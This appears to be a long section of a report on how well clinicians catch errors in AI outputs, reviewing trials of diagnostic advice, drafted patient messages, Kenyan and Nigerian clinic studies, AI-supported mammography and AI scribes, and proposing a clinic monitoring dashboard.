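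An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same gap. Sánchez describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

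These figures are close to catch rates but may be slightly low, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The effect was very large, and experience reduced it but did not eliminate it. However, no radiologist saw the same wrong suggestions attributed to a human colleague.

The dispute over why doctors are misled matters to a clinic choosing a remedy, though not to the patient. Warning doctors that the AI makes mistakes could help if they trust machines too much. But if any confident wrong statement would mislead them, showing them facts that contradict it, such as the list of diagnoses in the chart, may help more.

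### Errors in drafted patient messages

The experiment most like the ibuprofen example is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

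- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whose illness the draft put down to a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and the ketoacidosis was missed by 15. The doctors therefore caught at most 33% of the errors overall, and only one doctor corrected all four.

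Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias, burnout and a tendency to relax when most drafts are sound as possible reasons for the missed errors, but the simulation didn't test these explanations. It also didn't include a comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, some of whom might also have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The results are strong evidence that doctors can let dangerous drafts through, but they don't show that patients would have received better replies without AI.

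### Confidence signals and responsibility notices

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with a *nudge*, a cue meant to influence a decision without restricting it. As before, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and doctors could choose whether to consult it.

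The nudge consisted of a note of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial, the colour depends on the average of confidence ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and give a red light.

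Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on accuracy across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's main result doesn't include a catch rate, so it doesn't show whether these doctors rejected more of the wrong advice, made better use of the correct advice, or both. Because the trial tested the two parts of the nudge together, it also can't show whether the accuracy note contributed anything.

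The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models had a fair chance of detecting them. Similar models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. A wrong recommendation could then get a green light, and a doctor might check it less carefully than if there were no light.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied what doctors were told about responsibility. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 96 licensed physicians in China each diagnosed 10 cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam. They recorded a first diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if they disagreed with the advice. Liu and Wu didn't plant any errors.

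| Responsibility notice | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making doctors fully responsible had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy or confidence. Sharing responsibility equally clearly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy. It also lowered accuracy, but that difference could have been due to chance. The reminder improved both accuracy and its match with confidence, raising accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

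The result for full responsibility matters to hospitals that rely on a clinician's signature as a safeguard. But with only 24 doctors in each group, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 10. The doctors also knew that no real patient or lawsuit was involved, so an on-screen notice probably put less pressure on them than real liability would.

The reason the reminder worked is less clear. Doctors who received it agreed with the AI more often than the control group and changed more of their diagnoses, which suggests that they accepted more good advice, but not necessarily that they caught more bad advice. However, the equal-responsibility group also agreed more and changed more, and its accuracy was the lowest of the four groups. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made those doctors less careful, but this is a guess because they didn't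 measure how responsible the doctors felt.

The confidence figure of 0.040 probably compares each doctor's average confidence with their average accuracy. Doctors in the reminder group were wrong on 28% of cases, so if Liu and Wu had measured the gap case by case, a figure this low would mean that doctors gave nearly all of their wrong answers the lowest possible confidence. A doctor can do well on a comparison of averages without knowing which answers are wrong, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

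### Changing who goes first

Another approach is to change when doctors see the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a custom version of GPT-4 that compares the doctor's analysis with its own, lists where they agree and disagree, and criticises each diagnosis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors used it on up to six cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using only conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

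Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first and then saw its recommendations. The second group's initial answers averaged 75%, which served as the baseline for both groups. Overall accuracy therefore rose under both arrangements, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. At least 96% of doctors in each group said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

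Some of the second group's improvement may have come from thinking about the case twice. A control group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much. Everett and colleagues also planted no errors, so the trial has no catch rate. The closest substitute is the change in the second group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps after the doctors saw the AI's analysis. These scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The revisions helped on average, but in those 8% of cases the doctor's first answer was better than the final one.

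Doctors are often advised to answer first as a protection against automation bias, so that they commit to an opinion before the AI can influence it. Unexpectedly, the trial by Everett and colleagues showed that the doctor's answer can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

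The improvement is notable because an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that doctors using an ordinary language model did not do significantly better than doctors without one. They also did significantly worse than the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned workflow for the difference. That is plausible, but the share of doctors who had never used generative AI was also lower in their trial, at 8% compared with 32% in the earlier one.

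Goh, Bunning and colleagues report another positive result in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, from doctors who revised their decisions with AI help. Willingness to revise is useful when the advice is right, but it led the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial to make errors.

Even in Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors didn't outperform the AI, which averaged 87% on its own, not significantly different from either group. There was no sign that adding a doctor to the AI improved the answers on these cases, so the result falls short of synergy, the most demanding of the three goals that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight.

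### Reviewing a consultation afterwards

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test in which an AI talked to the patient and a doctor reviewed the result later. The AI was a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It took the patient's history by text, while a second AI agent checked each reply and removed any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient. The system then wrote a structured note and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and plan.

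A primary care doctor with at least five years' experience read the note and the message beside the full transcript, which made it easier to check the note. The doctor could edit either one, then approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Patients received no individual advice until a doctor had authorised it, so this was pre-release review.

The study used actors as patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of less experienced primary care doctors, did the same job as the chatbot under the same restrictions. Independent physicians rated the chatbot's histories, summaries and proposals more highly than those of either group, and the decisions were also better after review. Reviewing the chatbot's work took less time than primary care doctors had needed for whole consultations in earlier research.

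The time saving is less certain than the quality result because it relies on a comparison with a different study. The quality result doesn't show that the reviewers caught errors, because a better draft leads to a better final decision even if the reviewer changes nothing. One note that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care, an omission that is easy to overlook in a well-organised document.

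Vedadi and colleagues also acknowledge their study probably underestimates clinicians, because doctors don't normally take a history without being allowed to discuss what might be wrong. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures, possibly because they were more used to working this way.

### Good advice that doctors left out

Doctors can use AI badly by accepting bad advice or by ignoring good advice, which is a similar mistake to a false override. The best evidence of this second mistake comes from NOHARM, a test of how often AI advice could harm patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) based the test's cases on real requests from generalist doctors to specialists at Stanford. The current version of the paper adds a randomised study from April 2026 with 101 US generalist physicians.

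Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two, could chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case by how much each would help or harm the patient. On the main score, plans gained points for including the right actions and lost points for including harmful ones.

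Physicians performed better overall in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. They still scored below the leading models working alone, and many made little use of the chatbot. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that the plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's advice, if the physicians had added every recommendation the chatbot gave them.

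This calculation suggests that physicians and the AI made different mistakes, so each could have made up for some of the other's. But it may exaggerate how much good advice the physicians failed to use. An AI system did the scoring, and it was strict about omissions and often gave no credit for actions that a plan only implied. A physician may also leave out routine counselling or follow-up because a colleague would take it for granted. The study contained no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether physicians who accepted more advice would also have accepted more mistakes.

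Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the potentially severe errors made by the AI systems in the benchmark. Because omissions can be harder to notice, reviewers may do worse on real AI output than on planted errors that are mostly false statements.

### What written cases can't show

In all of these experiments, doctors had fewer distractions than in a working clinic. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case, while the physician in the ibuprofen example spent one minute. Written cases also supply most of the relevant facts, whereas in practice a doctor has to find them by questioning and examining the patient or searching the chart.

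Errors were also unusually common where researchers planted them. In both of Qazi and colleagues' trials, half of the cases that could contain errors did, and in the message simulation 22% of the drafts were wrong. Researchers have little choice about this, because if only 3% of outputs were wrong, a doctor reviewing six would have an 83% chance of seeing no error. But the airport research described earlier suggests that people more often miss things they rarely see, so catch rates in a clinic could be lower than in these experiments. They could also be higher, because doctors may take more care when a real patient could be hurt.

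None of the trials tested habituation, the gradual loss of response to something familiar. A traffic light that doctors notice for 75 minutes may have little effect after six months, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors could also tire of their reminders. A test would need to follow the same reviewers for months and measure their catch rate repeatedly.

The outcomes were scores for written answers, not effects on patients. A wrong first diagnosis might do no harm if a blood test corrects it the next day, while a small omission could be fatal. Studies in Kenyan clinics, covered in the next section, come closer to measuring effects on patients.

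The results also go out of date quickly. The language models that doctors used went from GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25 to GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5 in the same project. The potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across the systems in their benchmark, so a catch rate measured with one model may not apply to another.

A more accurate model could make reviewers less watchful and still mean that fewer errors reach patients. Suppose an older model is wrong in 10 of every 100 outputs and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, so six reach patients. If its replacement is wrong in only three of every 100 and reviewers, seeing fewer errors, catch just 20%, then 2.4 reach patients.

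## Evidence from clinics and screening programmes

Studies in working clinics avoid some weaknesses of written cases, but researchers don't plant the errors, so they have to decide afterwards which AI outputs were wrong. They usually decide by reading the notes, and a study in Nigeria suggests that this can make AI look more helpful than it is.

### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors but can diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The clinical officer then decided whether to revise the notes or ignore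 the comments, and each such decision counts here as a human review.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a random sample of 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. Kenyan physicians compared the original notes, the AI's advice and the final notes. They rated 99% of the advice as consistent with local guidelines. In 50 cases the AI had invented or misread information, such as reading "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision.

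The physicians judged 115 outputs (7.8%) to be potentially harmful, most often because they recommended an inappropriate medicine or left out a critical diagnosis. Clinicians appeared to follow the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48.

This is close to a catch rate from real practice. Counting only the 48 cases, clinicians caught 42% of the harmful outputs (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%). If every clinician who partly adopted the advice had left out the harmful part, the figure would be 78%. Even 42% is higher than the catch rate in the simulation with drafted patient messages, where doctors caught at most 33%, although the tasks and errors were very different.

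These figures all depend on the physicians' judgement. Most consultations had only one rater, and a second physician independently rated a random 10%. Of the 37 outputs rated as major safety concerns, 10 came from a single rater. Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major cases and found that many were judgement calls. In most, the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than recommending something harmful itself.

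That finding makes it harder to say what "adopted" means. Suppose a clinical officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and the AI approves it. The antibiotic stays in the final notes, so a rater could record that the clinician followed harmful advice, even though the patient would have received it anyway. The raters applied a stricter rule to revisions, attributing them to the AI only if the new text matched its advice and differed from the original notes. Even then, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge, the clinician might already have been planning the change. The study had no comparison group of consultations without AI.

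Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose clinicians had received harmful advice, and found no harm from it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the group was small and the records may be incomplete. Clinicians adopted the advice for 67 patients, and by the rule of three, finding no harm among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Patients who got worse and went to another provider might not appear in Penda's records.

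### Bad advice followed and good advice ignored

The physicians also found safety problems in 547 (37%) of the original notes. The AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 cases. In 362 others, they kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

| AI advice | Clinician acted on it, fully or partly | Clinician did not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 67 | 48 |
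| Helpful, about a risk already in the notes | 118 | 362 |

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice (58%) than beneficial advice (22%). The 22% seems to be 118 ÷ 547, a denominator that includes some notes where the AI gave no helpful guidance. Counting only the cases in the table gives 118 ÷ 480, or 25%, which is still well below 58%.

Clinicians might not have found the harmful advice more persuasive, though. In 62% of consultations they made no changes that the raters attributed to the AI. A clinician who left a plan unchanged without reading the AI's comments could be counted as following bad advice if the AI had wrongly endorsed the plan, or as ignoring good advice if it had rightly criticised it.

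Penda's clinicians adopted harmful advice from the AI tool in 67 cases and ignored helpful advice in 362. Warning them to be more sceptical might have reduced the first number but increased the second. Clinicians in a parallel study said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit local conditions, for example when it suggested a drug their clinic didn't have. Advice better suited to local conditions could therefore help with both kinds of mistake.

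### A randomised trial in the same clinics

The audit couldn't show whether patients did better with the AI than without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this in the same 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI advice and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Randomising clinicians instead of patients kept each clinician in one group, so that those who learned from the AI wouldn't apply those lessons to patients in the comparison group. The tool now gave advice automatically as clinicians wrote their notes, instead of only when they asked.

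The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

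The unadjusted and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% in the comparison group. If patients at a clinic like this did worse for reasons unrelated to the AI, the unadjusted results would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

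The AI did improve the notes. In a review of 2,000 consultations, experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and an appropriate treatment plan in the AI group, with odds about 70% higher for each. Agweyu and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of better care as well as better documentation. They may be right, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and an outcome that affects only 2% of them may not reveal a real improvement. But the AI could also have helped clinicians write more convincing notes without changing much for patients. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the groups did not clearly differ in their use of antibiotics or malaria drugs for the conditions the researchers tracked.

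Agweyu and colleagues describe the AI as safe. An independent review linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to use of the AI. The researchers caution, however, that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in outcomes such as death or hospitalisation would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Responses to 1,000 serious alerts

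The AI showed the clinician a red alert when it classified something in the notes as seriously wrong. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 (91.8%) and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their responses (71.6%) clinically unjustified.

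Most of these unjustified responses must have been to good advice. Even if all 82 alerts without a "safe and appropriate" rating led to unjustified responses, at least 634 would have been to advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts in total, so they must have followed some or all of the advice in most of the unjustified cases (at least 484). The typical failure was probably to act on only part of a good recommendation.

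Software that records only whether a clinician acted on an alert would therefore miss much of the problem. After a sepsis alert, a nurse might order the blood test but forget the antibiotics, and the log would still show a prompt response. An audit of alerts needs to check each recommended action separately.

The 71.6% is also based on judgements made after the event. A clinician might skip a recommended test because the patient can't pay for it, or a referral because the patient refuses to go. Unless the clinician records the reason, a reviewer may see only an unexplained omission. The alerts also came from consultations in which the AI detected a possible problem, so they don't show how clinicians respond to its advice in general.

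### Comparing notes with patients in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers who read the notes reach the same conclusions as doctors who examine the patients. In the first half of 2025, health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could then revise it.

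A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither the health worker's plan nor the AI's advice affected the patient's care. Later, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, which gave them a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans.

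In 95% of consultations, the health workers said the AI helped them provide better care. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of consultations, but reporting one meant extra paperwork. When they left the study, more than half agreed that the AI's advice had contained errors.

The physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI slightly reduced the number of plans with missing medicines or care instructions, but it increased the number of tests that the physicians considered useless, from about 8 per 100 patients to 10.

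For 59 patients, academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital also reviewed the plans. They had the on-site physicians' notes and the test results, but had not met the patients. Their ratings were much more favourable to the AI:

| Share of plans with at least one error, same 59 patients | Original plan | Plan revised with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the records | About 63% | About 48% |
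| On-site physicians, who had examined the patients | About 93% | About 90% |

The researchers chose patients whose original plans seemed especially harmful or whose plans had changed a lot in quality, so these percentages don't apply to all patients. With only 59 cases, chance could also explain some of the gap between the two groups of physicians. The finding that on-site physicians saw almost no benefit is firmer because it comes from 450 patients.

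The laboratory results support the on-site physicians. After reading the AI's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive. They usefully removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also removed one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Overall, the AI did not significantly change how often the plans matched treatment to the three conditions.

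Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether health workers filtered the AI's advice. They used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations and found that the AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about 37% of the changes that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so by this measure they were hardly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

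This working paper had not been peer reviewed. The on-site physicians' plans are an imperfect standard because some patients may have told the physician things they hadn't told the health worker. The health workers also knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have taken less care than usual.

### What this means for audits of notes

A reviewer who reads only the notes can judge whether the diagnosis and treatment fit the recorded symptoms. If the clinician failed to ask about a symptom, the plan can fit the notes and still be wrong. The AI has the same limitation when it reads the same notes, so its advice can make a plan more consistent with them without making it better for the patient. When Abaluck and colleagues instead gave the model the physicians' descriptions of the symptoms, its recommendations on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion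 per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

Missing information may not fully explain why the two groups of physicians disagreed. A manual check suggested that much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians placed more value than the on-site physicians did on the extra treatment that the AI prompted. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have had good reason to doubt that these patients would keep taking the tablets. The study can't show which group was right.

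The audit of records caught the error in the ibuprofen message because the woman's chart listed her kidney disease. If no doctor had yet diagnosed it, the auditor would have passed the draft too. A clinic should therefore check a small part of its audit sample against evidence from outside the notes. It could phone some patients, have a second clinician examine a few on the same day, or compare the notes with later test results and diagnoses. This is expensive, but even 50 such cases could show whether the audit of notes systematically misses errors.

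Both Penda studies share a weakness because the audit physicians, the experts who rated the notes and the panel that judged the alerts all relied on records. The findings are probably more reliable on what clinicians did with the AI's advice than on how good the resulting care was.

### One radiologist or two for a mammogram

Breast screening is a better test of human review because missed cancers are often found later, without anyone having to judge a note. In Sweden's standard programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

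The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Radiologists also used the software as an aid while reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that their reading workload fell by 44%. If every woman would otherwise have had two readings, this means about 88% had only one.

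The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next routine screening. The counts in the table below come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

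| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 among 53,043 women | 93 among 52,872 women |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The European panel describes the 12% fall in interval cancers in MASAI as not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than double reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that it met this aim.

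EMJ's *AI-Supported Mammograms Favourable to Double Reading* reports that the improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. However, radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in that time. Some would have shown up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The European panel considers a genuine benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide better evidence.

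### How far the mammography result extends

MASAI is good evidence for matching review effort to risk. Radiologists did far fewer readings, and the interval cancer rate was no higher than under double reading, within the trial's non-inferiority margin. But the radiologists also had the software's help while they read, so the trial doesn't show that the risk score alone achieved this. Two readers with that help for every mammogram might have done even better.

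The task was also unusually well suited to this approach, because readers had to answer the same narrow question about every mammogram and the programme could count interval cancers afterwards. The developers had trained and tested the software on over 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries. Drafted patient messages can go wrong in many more ways, and a clinic may never learn that a patient followed bad advice. A clinic copying MASAI would first have to show that its risk score separates safe drafts from dangerous ones, then find a way to count the errors that get through.

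At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it does not directly support removing human review from low-risk cases. The prostate MRI system that Shojaei and colleagues analyse does remove it. The single reader matters because the AI score misses some cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the remaining cancers.

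A newer version of the same software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed (44.5%). An update can therefore change which cases receive a second reading, even if the programme keeps the same rule. Programmes should recheck the rule with each new version, as clinics should after a change to a confidence score.

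The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists other limits of the trial, which used one type of mammography machine and one AI system in a single country. Most of its radiologists were experienced, and a less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss cancers that a second reader would catch.

### Errors left in signed notes

For AI scribes, the most useful measure of review would be the number of errors that remain after the clinician has corrected and signed the note. Field studies instead mostly measure the quality of the drafts or how much clinicians edit them.

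*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the AI's notes (4.7%) for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated from 0 to 5 how much harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. The results show what kinds of errors a clinic's reviewers need to catch, but don't measure how many they catch. The physicians were rating drafts of their own consultations, so any errors they overlooked would not be counted.

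Clinicians correct important content in AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders analysed notes from 200 consultations. Clinicians most often edited orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and descriptions of diagnoses (25.9%). Edits to language style were much less common (7.2%). Many edits corrected factual mistakes, while others added specialist detail or clarified how certain a diagnosis was.

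This is better evidence of active review than a count of changed words, and it shows that drafts often need clinical corrections. But a study of edits can't reveal the errors clinicians didn't correct.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians who audited a random sample of their own notes found occasional hallucinations and omissions. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submission. Requiring that review is sensible, but self-auditing is a poor way to test whether it works, because a clinician who forgot a detail of the consultation when signing the note will probably not remember it during the audit.

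Older research on speech recognition shows that the problem predates AI scribes. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviewed 32 studies published between 2008 and 2025. It cites an emergency department where 71% of speech-recognised notes contained at least one error, and gives 15% as the share with a critical error. Elsewhere it lists 71% among rates of wrongly transcribed words, which appears to confuse the share of notes containing an error with the share of words that were wrong.

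Most of the 32 studies are about speech recognition rather than scribes that write a whole note, so their error rates may not apply to current products. Atiku and colleagues also found little research linking accuracy to patient safety. A wrong word in a signed note may have no effect, or it may lead another clinician to give the wrong drug.

Errors in signed notes may also create work for people who weren't at the consultation. Preston and colleagues point out that a scribe could record a tentative discussion as a definite plan, leaving a note that doesn't match the orders in the record. A receptionist or another doctor then has to work out what was agreed. A clinic could track the number of these queries as an inexpensive warning sign, although this would reveal only the errors that someone noticed.

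A clinic would need the recording, the draft and the signed note to measure the catch rate properly. Suppose an independent clinician listens to 200 consultations and finds 120 errors in the drafts, of which 45 remain in the signed notes. The physicians caught 75 of the 120 errors, a catch rate of 62.5%. If they also introduced 10 errors while editing, the signed notes contain 55 errors.

The clinic should do the same for notes written without AI, because physicians also forget things and make typing mistakes. If 200 of those notes contain 80 errors of similar severity, patients may be better off with the AI scribe, even though reviewers miss more than a third of its mistakes. If they contain only 30, the scribe has made the record less reliable.

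## Monitoring the measures and changing the level of review

A clinic needs to monitor its catch rate regularly because the rate can change. The vendor may update the model, experienced reviewers may leave, or reviewers may have less time for each message when volume rises in winter. Monitoring also helps the clinic decide whether clinicians can safely review fewer of the AI's outputs.

### A dashboard with six measures

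Most of what the clinic needs fits on one page. The owners and actions below are suggestions.

| Measure | Denominator | Owner | Breakdown | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | All reviews due | Duty manager | Urgent or routine; patient's language | Call in reviewers or narrow the AI's use |
| Review coverage | All AI outputs | Clinical lead | Risk group; clinic site | Hold unreviewed outputs and find out how they got through |
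| Record completeness | All outputs in the vendor's count | Records manager | Risk group; clinic site | Repair the log and trace the missing outputs |
| Audit coverage | All AI outputs | Audit lead | Risk group; age, sex and ethnicity | Audit more outputs from the neglected group |
| Catch rate | All errors in a blind second reading, or all seeded errors | Medical director | Type of error; patient group | Give reviewers more time or add a second reviewer |
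| Time to correction | All errors found after release | Patient safety lead | Severity; patient's language | Contact the affected patients and fix the delay |

*Time to correction* ends only when the people affected know about the error. Like turnaround, it should include overdue items that are still open.

A duty manager can improve turnaround by hurrying reviewers, so someone else should be responsible for the catch rate. Both people should see both figures. Each also needs the authority to take the action in the last column. For example, the duty manager needs to be able to call in another physician when the queue grows.

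The breakdowns matter because a good overall figure can hide poor service to one group. Suppose clinicians finish 97% of 3,600 reviews of English messages on time, but only 77% of 400 reviews of messages in other languages. The overall figure is 95%, which meets the target. In a small group, a single error in 20 audited outputs gives an error rate of 5%, so the clinic can combine several months of data before drawing conclusions.

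The measures also need different schedules. A duty manager can check turnaround every day, while a clinic that seeds 60 errors over three months can estimate its catch rate only once a quarter.

### An allowance for late reviews

A 95% turnaround target on 4,000 monthly reviews allows 200 late ones. If 120 are late by day 10, the clinic can project the month's total:

- 120 ÷ 10 = 12 late reviews a day
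- 12 × 30 = 360 late reviews by the end of the month.

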